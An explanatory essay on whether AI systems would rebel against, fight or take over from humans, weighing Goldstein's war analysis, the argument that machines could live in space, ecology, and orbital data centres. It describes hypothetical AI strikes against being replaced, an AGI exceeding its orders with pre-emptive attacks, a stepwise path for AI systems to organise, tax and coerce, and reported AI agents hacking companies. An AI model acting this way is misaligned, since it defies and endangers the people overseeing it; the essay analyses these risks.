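# Would AI Fight Humans? Rebellion, War and the Argument That Machines Could Live Elsewhere

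## What would count as a rebellion, a war or a takeover

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks that once required a human mind, such as writing, planning and programming. Long before such programs existed, people wondered whether machines built to serve would turn on their makers. Today the question belongs mostly to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in the field have begun to borrow ideas from political scientists who study war. Some writers argue that machines will never fight humans, because machines can live where humans cannot and so have nothing to fight over. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by fighting.

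The popular picture comes from fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers rise up and kill every human but one. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, the military computer network Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors, who fight back.

### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the work humans do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines AGI a little more strictly in its glossary, as a hypothetical system that can do all or almost all cognitive tasks.

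In this report, superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on building it for now, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence", according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. This newer use is much looser and includes even email filters.

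A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend and do not want. Its "goals" are the outcomes it steers towards, and it can have them without malice, feelings or desires. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a different goal from the one they intended. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that sufficient safety measures might still keep it in check.

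### Four events that popular talk runs together

**Rebellion** is organised refusal or attack by AI systems against the humans in authority over them. Suppose a shipping company runs forty warehouses with AI systems, and all forty stop loading lorries until the managers drop a plan to replace the systems with a newer model. This strike would be a rebellion, even if nobody got hurt and technicians ended it on the second day by cutting the power. An attack by machines that answer to no human would not be a rebellion, because those machines have no human authority to rebel against. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the word in this way, predicting that a form of alignment which patronises and controls AGI will very probably end in an "AGI rebellion".

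**War** is large-scale, sustained violence between two sides that are each fighting for some goal and able to hurt the other. Suppose AI systems hold a chain of data centres and drone factories, and a coalition of governments tries to shut them down. For eight months, each side bombs and sabotages the other. Cities lose power, the AI systems lose half their chips, and neither side can defeat the other.

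**Takeover** means that AI systems gain effectively all power, with or without a fight. Suppose that over twenty years governments hand their budgets, courts and armies to AI systems because the systems do the work better than officials did. A parliament then votes to take the army back, but its orders have no effect. This would be a takeover even though there was no fighting. Bengio and colleagues would call it *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. In *active* loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human oversight.

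Loss of control is broader than takeover. A program that copies itself across rented servers, and that nobody can delete, is beyond control but may still have hardly any power. Uuk and colleagues describe a scale from earlier work that grades such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop, a "bounded" loss of control does great harm but people can end it, and a "strict" one does great harm and persists. On this scale, the warehouse stoppage is a deviation and the parliament's predicament is a strict loss of control.

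**Displacement** occurs when machine activity incidentally deprives humans of what they need to live, without anyone attacking them. Suppose machine-run factories outbid farmers for a river's water, and the harvest downstream fails three years in a row. The machines running the factories are not hostile to the farmers and may have no information about them.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, draws much the same line between displacement and war. He complains that people who write about AI risk have concentrated on an AGI that carries out its task in some unforeseen and catastrophic way, and have neglected one that comes to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them. His complaint is about emphasis, and both dangers may be real. Showing that machines would have no motive to attack helps answer the fear of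 war, but it doesn't address the danger of displacement.

### When a conflict is a war

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) offers what he calls the first careful analysis of the possibility. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal. The definition does not require states or territory, but it excludes riots, which are too short, and murders, which are too small. Disagreement alone is not war either, because two sides that fail to agree may just stop dealing with each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which studies whether humans would keep any bargaining power beside far more capable AI, explicitly lets disagreement take forms other than war.

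Goldstein then sets three conditions that AI systems must meet before war with them is a serious prospect.

They must have goals that conflict with human goals. Goldstein expects AI systems to have goals because companies are trying to build systems that act on their own over long periods, and a system without goals would be of little use for that. He expects conflict partly because developers cannot simply write a goal into a modern AI system. They shape its behaviour through rewards, and the reward may measure the wrong thing, or the system may learn the wrong lesson from it, as with the coin. Another reason, called instrumental convergence, is that more power, autonomy and resources help with almost any goal, and humans have uses for the same things.

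They must also reason strategically, which means predicting what others will decide and planning around those predictions. An epidemic can kill more people than an army, but it is not a war, because a virus cannot choose to hold back in order to win a concession. Strategic reasoning requires the ability to plan, some understanding of what others believe and want, awareness of one's own situation, and the ability to deceive.

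Finally, the AI systems must have roughly human-level power. Goldstein means systems that could mount cyberattacks, drone attacks, or chemical or biological terrorism, but are not so strong that human resistance would make no difference.

This last condition limits war to cases where the AI is neither too weak nor too strong. A weak misaligned system may have goals that clash with ours but no means of acting on them, and its operators might notice and switch it off. Goldstein compares a system at the other extreme to humans who step on ant-hills. The ants lose everything, but nobody would call it a war, because the humans lose nothing and have no reason to negotiate. Goldstein's bargaining model, taken from political science, assumes that each side weighs what it would lose by fighting against the terms of a deal, so it no longer applies when one side would lose almost nothing.

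*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a small game in which the humans' choice determines whether a fight with an AGI is a war or a takeover. The human authorities choose whether to trust the AGI or strike first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AGI fights while the humans trust it, it takes over and the humans suffer a catastrophe. If it fights while they are striking, the result is a war in which both sides suffer heavy losses.

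Goldstein calls the middle range wide, which is probably the most debatable step in his set-up. If AI systems gained power slowly, humans and machines might spend decades as rough equals. If they gained it in a few months, war would be possible only briefly, and whatever came afterwards would need another name. Power also differs from intelligence. A superintelligence that can reach nothing outside one building may have less power than a small country, while a group of middling systems that runs the electricity grid may have a great deal. This distinction helps resolve an oddity in Goldstein's paper, which lists a single superintelligent agent among the possible parties to a war even though it sets aside systems dramatically stronger than humans. These positions are consistent only as long as humans can still do the superintelligence some harm.

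So "machines will never go to war with us" could come true in a way nobody would want, if machines became too strong to need a war.

### How machines without a government might act together

One objection is that war requires organisation, and AI systems lack the treasuries, chains of command and police that states have. A million programs, each acting alone on its own grievance, would not be organised enough to fight as an army.

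Goldstein's first reply is that AI systems might build something like a government through individually modest steps. They could start with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers, and then pool resources for something that benefits all of them, such as research into making AI more capable. Next they could adopt voting rules to turn many preferences into one decision. They could then raise money for a police force that defends them against hostile humans and rogue machines, and expand it until it could hold off a small state. That force would allow them to levy taxes and enforce payment. They could make decisions through online polls, use cryptocurrencies to run a treasury without any human government's help, and use cyberattacks to punish members who refuse to comply. A very large corporation made up of AI systems could also become something like a government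 if it protected AI interests and grew rich enough to rival a state.

Goldstein offers this as a possible path, not a forecast, and it could fail in places. AI systems that own nothing have no resources to pool, and a strike achieves little if managers can restart the strikers from a clean copy. Goldstein also sees ways to make the path harder. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces a man with six bullets. The mob should win, but it loses if its members cannot coordinate. AI systems with very different designs and ways of thinking might have the same trouble coordinating, but copies of a single model might not, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do.

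Goldstein also replies that war does not require a second government. Most wars today are civil wars, and they cause most war casualties. AI systems might live inside existing countries with fewer rights than the human inhabitants. Humans and AI systems would then be rather like two ethnic groups under one state. He thinks enslavement is perhaps the most likely outcome, and that it would give the AI systems a powerful incentive to revolt. They could fight as guerrillas and disrupt a human government without close coordination. The danger would be greatest in countries with weak political institutions, which are already the most prone to civil war. An AI victory there could produce an AI state capable of later wars with other states.

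Much of this depends on what humans do beforehand. Goldstein sketches three futures, in which humans enslave AI systems, bring them into existing states with partial legal protection that may grow, or set up a democratic AI government to make war less likely. The reply about civil war seems the stronger of the two because it requires much less of the machines.

### Hard cases

If two governments send swarms of robots against each other, the war is still between humans, even if no soldiers are near the front, because the goals belong to the governments. Skidelsky (2025), in *Robots as Weapons of War*, is concerned with what becomes of AI when people see it mainly as a weapon, and in this case it is only a weapon. It is harder to call the conflict a war between humans when they have less control over the robots. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that autonomous systems in American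 and Chinese military programmes already make targeting decisions faster than humans can verify them. A reasonable test is whether the robots stop when the governments make peace, as weapons would. If they fight on for ends of their own, they have become a party to the war.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario that is harder to classify. Two AGI systems announce that they are the new government. A minority of humans accept, the rest refuse, and the two human camps fight a world war, which the AGI side wins. The survivors live comfortably under machine rule until the machines have built a robot economy that no longer needs them. Then the machines begin to harvest living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. The war is between humans, one side of which has AGI allies with their own goals, and it ends in a takeover.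 Stripping the land of everything people live on would be displacement. Using the people themselves as material is more than a side effect. It is a massacre of a kind that a completed takeover would make possible, rather than a war, because the victims cannot fight back.

A single AI system could fight a war under Goldstein's definition, which covers a lone agent as well as a swarm or a government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a hypothetical AGI that is ordered to defend computer networks, interprets its orders broadly, and launches pre-emptive attacks on any system it judges potentially hostile. Whether this is a war depends on how large the violence is, how long it lasts, and whether each side can hurt the other. It would be an accident with a misaligned machine if engineers stopped the system the same afternoon, but a war if the attacks went on for months while hospitals lost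 power and people died. It would hardly be a rebellion at first, because the system would be following its orders as it understood them. The system would become a lone rebel if it carried on after its operators told it to stop.

Cyberattacks are another hard case for the definition. Goldstein requires violence, but he also thinks a conflict between AI and humans might be mainly digital, fought over access to information or control of large parts of the internet. The sensible reading is that an attack on computers counts as violent when it kills people or wrecks things they depend on. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* mentions incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. On this reading, those incidents were break-ins rather than acts of war.

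## The argument that machines could live elsewhere and leave us alone

Zeljko Svedic's blog essay *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*, which was online by May 2015, is one of the clearest popular statements of the separate-habitats argument. The "singularity" is the day when machines become more intelligent than people, and the "bias" is our habit of assuming that other minds would need and want what we do. Svedic is a Croatian entrepreneur whose company tests programmers' skills. He is not an AI researcher, but most parts of his argument reappear in later versions.

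### Different needs, different places

Svedic thinks most conflicts between species have one of two causes. Either the species compete for the same resources, or one of them acts irrationally, against its own long-term survival, as humans do when they pollute the planet they live on. He expects a superintelligence to avoid both, because it would need different resources from us and act more rationally than we do.

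The argument depends mainly on humans and machines needing different habitats. Humans need air, fresh water, food and mild temperatures, while computers need electricity, materials and a way to shed heat. A superintelligence could therefore settle in deserts, in the ocean depths or in deep space. Svedic argues that polar cold would help with cooling, that a vacuum is good for making electronics, and that strong, constant sunlight suits solar panels. Even a journey of a few hundred years to another star would be little trouble for something that lives forever. Marginally Clever Robots' *Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Kill Everyone*, a robot maker's blog post from 2017, adds that Earth is a bad place for machines because oxygen and water make them rust. The post also argues that a robot that can either fight its "parents" for their house or move out will move out, because fighting wastes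 energy.

The best-known objection is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes people and their cities apart, not out of hostility, but because their matter could become paperclips. Svedic replies that Earth is probably not a good place to make paperclips, or whatever else such a machine might want to make. That gives the machine a reason to build its best factories elsewhere, but no reason to spare Earth, since using Earth's matter would still let it make more paperclips.

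World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), an early reply to Svedic, argues that conflict is more likely than separation. A superintelligence will need a great deal of space and energy, and humans, who will control both when it first appears, may not want to give them up. The post also compares Svedic's machines to engineers who have no quarrel with bees but may destroy a hive or two while building a launch pad. Machines could likewise displace humans without being hostile to them, and Svedic's account allows for this.

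Ten years later the same blogger had come much closer to Svedic. World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) suggests that a mind far beyond ours would most likely ignore us and retreat into a virtual universe of its own making. Unlike in Svedic's argument, the machine leaves because it finds human rules arbitrary or idiotic and decides that it and humans are incompatible. It would not need to travel into space, but its virtual universe would still run on physical computers that take up room and draw power, so the blogger's 2015 objection applies to this forecast too.

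### Schmidhuber's forecast

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist whose group developed long short-term memory, a widely used kind of neural network, in the 1990s. He makes a grander version of a claim that the roboticist Hans Moravec made decades earlier, that machines will go where we are not. At a United Nations summit covered in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Schmidhuber pointed out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He is right, because Earth as seen from the Sun is a disc 6,400 kilometres in radius, and at a distance of 150 million kilometres it catches about one part in 2.2 billion. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that AIs that set their own goals will go where most of the physical resources are, which is outer space and not "our little tiny biosphere", to build more robots, more AIs and more factories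 that copy themselves.

Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that Schmidhuber told an audience in 2016 that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050, and that AI would colonize the galaxy a few million years later. The headline wrongly applies the earlier date to the galaxy. By the 2017 talk, he had shortened the time needed to colonize the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years.

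Schmidhuber states the condition for all this most clearly in a podcast interview from July 2026, StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026). Somebody must first build a robot that can learn to operate all existing machines, because only then could machines make more of their own kind without us. He expects them to spread into space after that, perhaps starting with Mercury. He attributes the lack of such a robot to slow progress in hardware. Computing power per dollar grows tenfold every five years, or a millionfold in thirty, but he thinks walking robots have improved by perhaps a factor of three in twenty-five years. About twenty years ago, he and his colleagues worked with a baby-like robot that invented its own experiments. After three experiments, a tendon in one finger broke and a technician had to come and fix it. If he is right about the hardware, machines could be very clever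 for a long time before they are able to leave.

Schmidhuber also argues that superintelligent AIs would be interested mainly in one another. He told the consultancy BCG in 2017 that most beings are interested mainly in those like themselves, politicians in politicians and frogs in frogs. People don't kill all the ants just because people are smarter, he said, and the world's ants still weigh about as much as its humans. That is probably an overestimate. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) puts the weight of ants at about a fifth that of humans. A bigger problem with the comparison is that humans look more like gorillas than ants. Ants do well beside us because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live under a pavement. Gorillas need large forests and breed slowly, and our indifference has been much worse for them. Humans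 need farmland and rivers, and take twenty years to grow up.

He was also less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), an email interview with a forum writer. Quoting an earlier paper of his own, he said that once somebody publishes a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give such AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which goals help their AIs to multiply and dominate. This natural selection would favour the AIs that take the most, which are presumably also the least inclined to leave a planet alone, even if most of their factories are elsewhere.

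### Smith's proposal to make room

The American economics blogger Noah Smith treats separation as something people could help bring about. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) grants that a superintelligence might conceivably kill everyone, but he isn't very afraid of it. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* reprints the part of his post that explains why. In it, Smith asks why a superintelligence that could use all the world's water, energy, land and minerals would leave any for us.

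Smith's answer centers on local nonsatiation, the economic assumption that whatever someone has, there is always something very close to it that they would like better. A consumer with a *bliss point* breaks this assumption, because they want nothing more once they reach it. Smith thinks an AI that can rewrite its own utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, could give itself a bliss point. He suggests letting fairly smart AIs do this so that they become harmless stoners. He sees a milder form of this in rich societies, where consumption of goods has levelled off and people spend more on services.

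However, an AI deciding whether to rewrite its goals will judge the change by the goals it has now. A paperclip maximiser can foresee that a contented version of itself would make fewer paperclips, so it has good reason to refuse. Smith's technique would work better on an AI that cares about its own reward rather than the state of the world, but even that AI might want to guard the computers it runs on.

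Smith's other proposal is to change the AI's circumstances rather than its goals. Governments and companies could speed up the development of space, which is hostile to humans but much less so to robots and computers, so that humans and AI compete less for scarce resources on Earth. He notes that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others are already trying to put data centres in orbit. This seems the more useful idea for the cases people worry about, since an AI at its bliss point would not need resources from space.

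### The separation equilibrium

A longer version appeared on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, when a writer who goes by mkualquiera posted *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and an equilibrium here is a state that neither side has a reason to leave. The essay borrows many terms from mathematics and physics, but its economic idea is fairly simple. In its scenario, a superintelligence works too fast for people to take part in its business, and it comes to value things that are useless to people. mkualquiera gives these goods joke names such as "hyperwaffles", because we could no more understand them than medieval peasants could understand blockchain mining. The two economies have less and less to exchange and eventually become isolated from each other. The machines move to orbital platforms, deep-ocean installations and asteroids.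 People go back to crafts, care work, art and farming, and to their descendants it might seem as if superintelligence had never happened.

mkualquiera thinks the greatest danger would be to prevent this by force. A government that compels a superintelligence to stay in the human economy also pushes it into competing for the resources that humans use.

One reader asked why humans would survive the period in which a superintelligence is still working out how to supply itself elsewhere. The reader suggested that it might block out the Sun across the planet "for a year or ten" to get more computing power, and only then learn how to do without such measures. mkualquiera agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and even that it would be best not to build a superintelligence at all. The equilibrium is a possible end state, but humans might not survive long enough to reach it.

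Another reader doubted that a mind with refined tastes would stop needing ordinary matter. The reader argued that humans have always had to farm and strip-mine on a vast scale to satisfy their higher-level values, and that for anybody starting from Earth, its materials are easier to get. mkualquiera replied that Earth has only 0.0003% of the mass and energy in the solar system, so humans could gain time by making Earth slightly harder to take apart than everything else.

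The percentage is correct but misleading, because the Sun makes up nearly all the rest. Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has about one part in 2,500 of Earth's mass. The belt is a better source of metal than its mass suggests, because asteroids have very little gravity and are small enough to dig right through, while most of Earth's iron is in its unreachable core. Still, the claim that there is far more elsewhere is much stronger for sunlight than for metal.

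In a third exchange, about rivals, mkualquiera wrote that the first superintelligence would have no need to interfere with humans unless they tried to build another one to serve them. The newcomer might compete for its resources, or might resist its makers and turn hostile, and the first superintelligence would then have to treat human territory as a threat. To avoid this, mkualquiera wants humans and the machine to make a binding agreement in advance to stay separate. But peace would then depend on a treaty rather than on the two sides wanting nothing from each other.

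### The six premises

Put together from these writers and stated as strongly as possible, the separate-habitats argument runs as follows.

1. Rational agents fight only for scarce things that are worth more to them than the fight would cost.
2. Machines do not need what humans need.
3. What machines do need is more plentiful where humans do not live.
4. Machines can get to those places, and sustain themselves there, before they clash with humans.
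5. Once they have their supplies there, machines would leave our habitat alone.
6. Nothing else gives either side a reason to fight.

If all six are true, there will be no war. The argument is attractive because it depends so little on the machines' character. They need not be kind, obedient or grateful, and their makers need not have worked out how to give them the right goals. Even a thoroughly misaligned superintelligence would leave us in peace, because it would find plenty of what it needed elsewhere.

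The writers do not all support the same premises. Svedic argues mainly that machines need different things from us and that resources are plentiful elsewhere. Schmidhuber is strongest on the abundance of resources, but his remarks about robot hands make an early departure look doubtful. Smith's bliss point would explain why machines that have enough would stop taking more. mkualquiera accepts that we might not survive the period before separation. The last premise gets the least attention, although it has to rule out every motive for war except scarcity, for humans as well as machines. If any premise is false, this reason for expecting peace fails, but that would not prove that war is coming.

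A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a machine wants a quantity of metal that is worth *V* to it. It can try to take the metal from humans, with a probability *p* of winning and a cost *C* for the fight, or it can fetch the same quantity from an asteroid at a cost *T*. Fetching it is the better choice when

*V* − *T* > *pV* − *C*, or in other words when *T* < (1 − *p*)*V* + *C*.

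Smith's space programme would help by lowering *T*, and mkualquiera's advice to make Earth harder to take apart would help by raising *C*. But as machines grow stronger, *p* approaches 1 and *C* approaches 0, so the right-hand side also approaches 0. An overwhelmingly strong machine would choose the asteroid only if the trip took almost no effort.

The comparison also assumes that the machine wants only one load of metal. If it can use both the asteroid's metal and Earth's, it will still fight for Earth's whenever *pV* is greater than *C*, even if it already has the asteroid. The outcome then depends on whether machines that already have plenty would want more.

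### What ecology supports

Svedic's idea that species clash when they compete for the same things has a scientific background in ecology, where a niche is the set of conditions and resources a population needs to persist. The zoologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined the niche more precisely in *Concluding Remarks* (1957). He imagined a many-dimensional space with an axis for each condition or resource, such as temperature, moisture or prey size. He called the region of this space where a species could survive indefinitely its fundamental niche. The realised niche is the part it actually occupies when competitors are present.

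In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Georgy Gause described experiments in which he grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, on the same bacteria. Each did well alone. When he put them together, *Paramecium aurelia* flourished and *Paramecium caudatum* died out. But *P. caudatum* could live alongside *Paramecium bursaria*, because the two fed in different parts of the tube. The general rule, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species cannot coexist indefinitely if they depend on the same limited resource in the same way.

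This gives the separate-habitats argument some support. If machines and humans really used different resources, competition would not drive either out.

Svedic's examples show only where machines *could* live. A computer that can run at the South Pole can also run in a suburb of Frankfurt, so the machines' fundamental niche covers most of ours and much more. Hutchinson considered the case in which one species' fundamental niche lies wholly inside another's. If the species with the wider niche is also the better competitor inside the narrower one, the other species dies out. Both survive if the species with the narrower niche is the better competitor in at least part of it.

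Barnacles show how the happier outcome can come about. In a 1961 study, Joseph Connell watched two kinds on the rocks near Millport in Scotland. *Chthamalus* lived high on the shore, where it dried out for long periods, and *Balanus* lived lower down. When Connell kept *Balanus* away, *Chthamalus* survived well on the lower rocks. It was missing from them because *Balanus* grew faster and smothered, undercut or crushed it. *Balanus* could not stand the dry conditions at the top.

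Svedic compares machines to *Chthamalus*, the hardy species that lives on harsh ground. But *Chthamalus* stays there because other species outcompete it everywhere else. Machines would stay out of the temperate, well-watered parts of Earth if humans could outcompete them there, or if they chose to stay out for some other reason. It is hard to believe that humans could outcompete a superintelligence, and the ecological comparison does not provide another reason.

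Nor does competitive exclusion work in reverse. The rule is that species with the same niche cannot coexist. It doesn't follow that species with different niches are safe from each other. The standard equation for competition, which Gause used, makes the gap easy to see. For a population of *N*₁ humans beside *N*₂ machines, it would be

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(*K*₁ − *N*₁ − *αN*₂)/*K*₁.

Here *r*₁ is the human population's growth rate when there is plenty of room, *K*₁ is the number of humans the environment can support, and *α* measures how much of the humans' resources each machine uses, compared with one extra human. The separate-habitats argument in effect assumes that *α* is close to zero. In that case the human population settles at *K*₁, however many machines there are. But the equation treats *K*₁ as fixed. If the machines' activity heats the rivers, shades the fields or fouls the air,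 *K*₁ falls, and the human population falls with it even though *α* is still zero.

Species often destroy the habitats of others without competing with them for food. Palm-oil companies do not compete with orangutans for fruit, but they clear the forest in which orangutans live. Beavers eat bark and leaves, and the ponds behind their dams drown trees and whatever nests in them. A more drastic case came more than two billion years ago, when cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, filled the air with oxygen as a waste product. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, whose descendants survive today in oxygen-free places such as deep mud and animal guts.

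Species also change their needs over many generations, whereas engineers can redesign a machine in months. That could help if the designers chose chips and fuels that kept machines off farmland. It also means that today's computers are not a reliable guide to the niche that future machines will occupy.

### No drive to dominate, or a shared need for a cool planet

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun reach the same conclusion as Svedic without assuming that machines would live elsewhere. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank and so reproduce. But it is only an ability to pursue goals, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. The drive to survive came from natural selection, which AI systems have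 not been through, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give them.

Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other clever animals that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live more loosely and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and males sometimes fight over females. Zador and LeCun do expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they allow that superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but under human command.

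They are right that a machine would not want to rule merely because it was clever, which is a good objection to many science fiction plots. It is a much weaker objection to instrumental convergence, because a machine can have a reason to stay switched on without any instinct for survival. AI has not necessarily escaped natural selection either. Schmidhuber argued in 2011 that the AIs whose goals help them multiply will come to dominate. If he was right, machines could acquire something like a survival instinct in the same way that animals did.

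Zador and LeCun's argument also conflicts with Svedic's. His superintelligence has its own projects and will cross deserts and interstellar space to pursue them. Their machine would try to survive or spread only when its users' goals required it, so it would stay where its owners put it. Either description, if true, would be a reason for calm, but both cannot be true of the same machine.

James Lovelock's argument is closer to the opposite of Svedic's. Lovelock was the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), written with Bryan Appleyard, he predicted that electronic beings would soon design and build themselves and think perhaps ten thousand times faster than we do. He called them cyborgs, although they would have no flesh, and thought they might regard us much as we regard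 plants. But he did not expect a war, because the cyborgs would need a cool Earth just as we do. The Sun is slowly growing hotter, and living things help keep the temperature down, for instance by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The cyborgs would therefore have a reason to keep the living world going.

Lovelock expects peace because machines and humans both need a cool planet, whereas Svedic expects it because their needs differ. Lovelock avoids Gause's problem because one side can benefit from a cool planet without leaving less for the other, which isn't true of food in a tube. But his argument depends on the machines staying on Earth, since machines that could live well in the asteroid belt would have no need to keep Earth cool.

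Even machines that stayed on Earth might not need humans to keep it cool. Forests and algae remove carbon dioxide without human help, and an advanced enough civilisation could shade the planet with mirrors. Keeping Earth cool also wouldn't necessarily keep it habitable for people, since the temperature may still suit computers after crops have failed.

Marginally Clever Robots gives machines a reason to keep humans alive. A great solar flare might shut down every AI in the asteroid belt at once, and somebody would have to turn them back on. The post calls this "Mutually Assured Survival". But a superintelligence that saw the danger could presumably also shield a few spare robots to restart the others.

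## Where machines can work, and what they still need from Earth

Svedic proposed orbit and the ocean depths as homes for machines when hardly anyone had tried to run powerful computers in either. Engineers have since kept servers on the seabed for two years and trained a small language model on a satellite. These projects bear on the premises that machines have different needs from ours, could meet them more easily elsewhere, and could settle there before any clash. They support the claim that resources are plentiful elsewhere, at least for energy, much better than the claim that machines could soon manage without Earth.

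### Computers in orbit

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for data centres in space. The satellites would circle Earth above the line between day and night, where the Sun hardly ever sets. A solar panel there can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground. Far more energy is available further out, since the Sun's total power output is over 100 trillion times humanity's electricity generation.

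Large AI models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and ordinary links between satellites are too slow for this. Google proposes flying the satellites very close together, because a beam of light spreads out less over a short distance and so delivers more power to the receiver. In the example design, 81 satellites share a circle two kilometres across, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The links would have to carry about 10 terabits per second, and a laboratory test reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction.

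SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, plans to launch up to a million data-centre satellites in a project called Starmind. Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission authorised the launches on 25 November 2026. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across and generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* puts the average computing load at 175 kilowatts per satellite, so a million would draw 175 gigawatts, about three times as much as all the data centres on Earth drew in 2025.

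SpaceX has built almost none of this. Its licence gives it until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and until November 2040 to finish. Inc. Russia reports that Musk wants to start in the last quarter of 2027, but that outside experts interviewed by CNBC think the technology needs another decade of work. There has been some progress on the computer for the satellites, which the chip company Nvidia unveiled at the start of December 2026, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

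The AI hardware flown so far is tiny by comparison. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that satellites already use AI to spot clouds, check their own instruments and plan their work. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite about the size of a small refrigerator, carrying a single Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use by the thousand. The company used it to run one of Google's small language models and to train an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare. The H100 draws at most 700 watts, and one Starmind satellite would need about 250 times as much.

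Radiation is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The Google team tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam at a laboratory in California. Behind a centimetre of aluminium, a chip in the planned orbit would absorb an estimated 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The tested chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and nothing failed permanently even at 15,000 rad.

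A stray particle can also change a result without anybody noticing, which is a more awkward problem. In the tests this happened about once every 17 rad, or about nine times a year for each chip. That hardly matters for answering questions, since it would spoil roughly one answer in three million. Training is different because thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks. At the same rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would suffer a hidden error every six minutes, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the effect on training needs more study. Earth's magnetic field shields low orbits from much of the radiation from the Sun and the rest of the galaxy, but the asteroid belt has no such protection.

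### The price of getting there

Whether any of this pays depends largely on launch costs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google take the cost of launching one kilowatt of solar power, spread it over the satellite's life, and compare it with the $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centres pay for a kilowatt of electricity. At today's price of about $3,600 per kilogram, launching a satellite like SpaceX's newer Starlink internet satellites costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $810. They think the price could fall to $200 by about 2035 if it keeps dropping by a fifth each time the total mass launched doubles. This would take about 180 flights a year by Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket.

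SpaceX is counting on lighter satellites. Jacobs, in *Elon Musk merges xAI into SpaceX with plans for space-based AI infrastructure*, quotes Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, about half the mass per kilowatt in Google's example. If these satellites lasted five years, they would match the cost of the most expensive American electricity at a launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram, and the cheapest at about $285. These figures exclude the cost of the satellites, so the actual break-even launch prices are lower.

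Orbital data centres might compete with those on the ground some time in the 2030s, but their factories, rockets and customers would still be on Earth.

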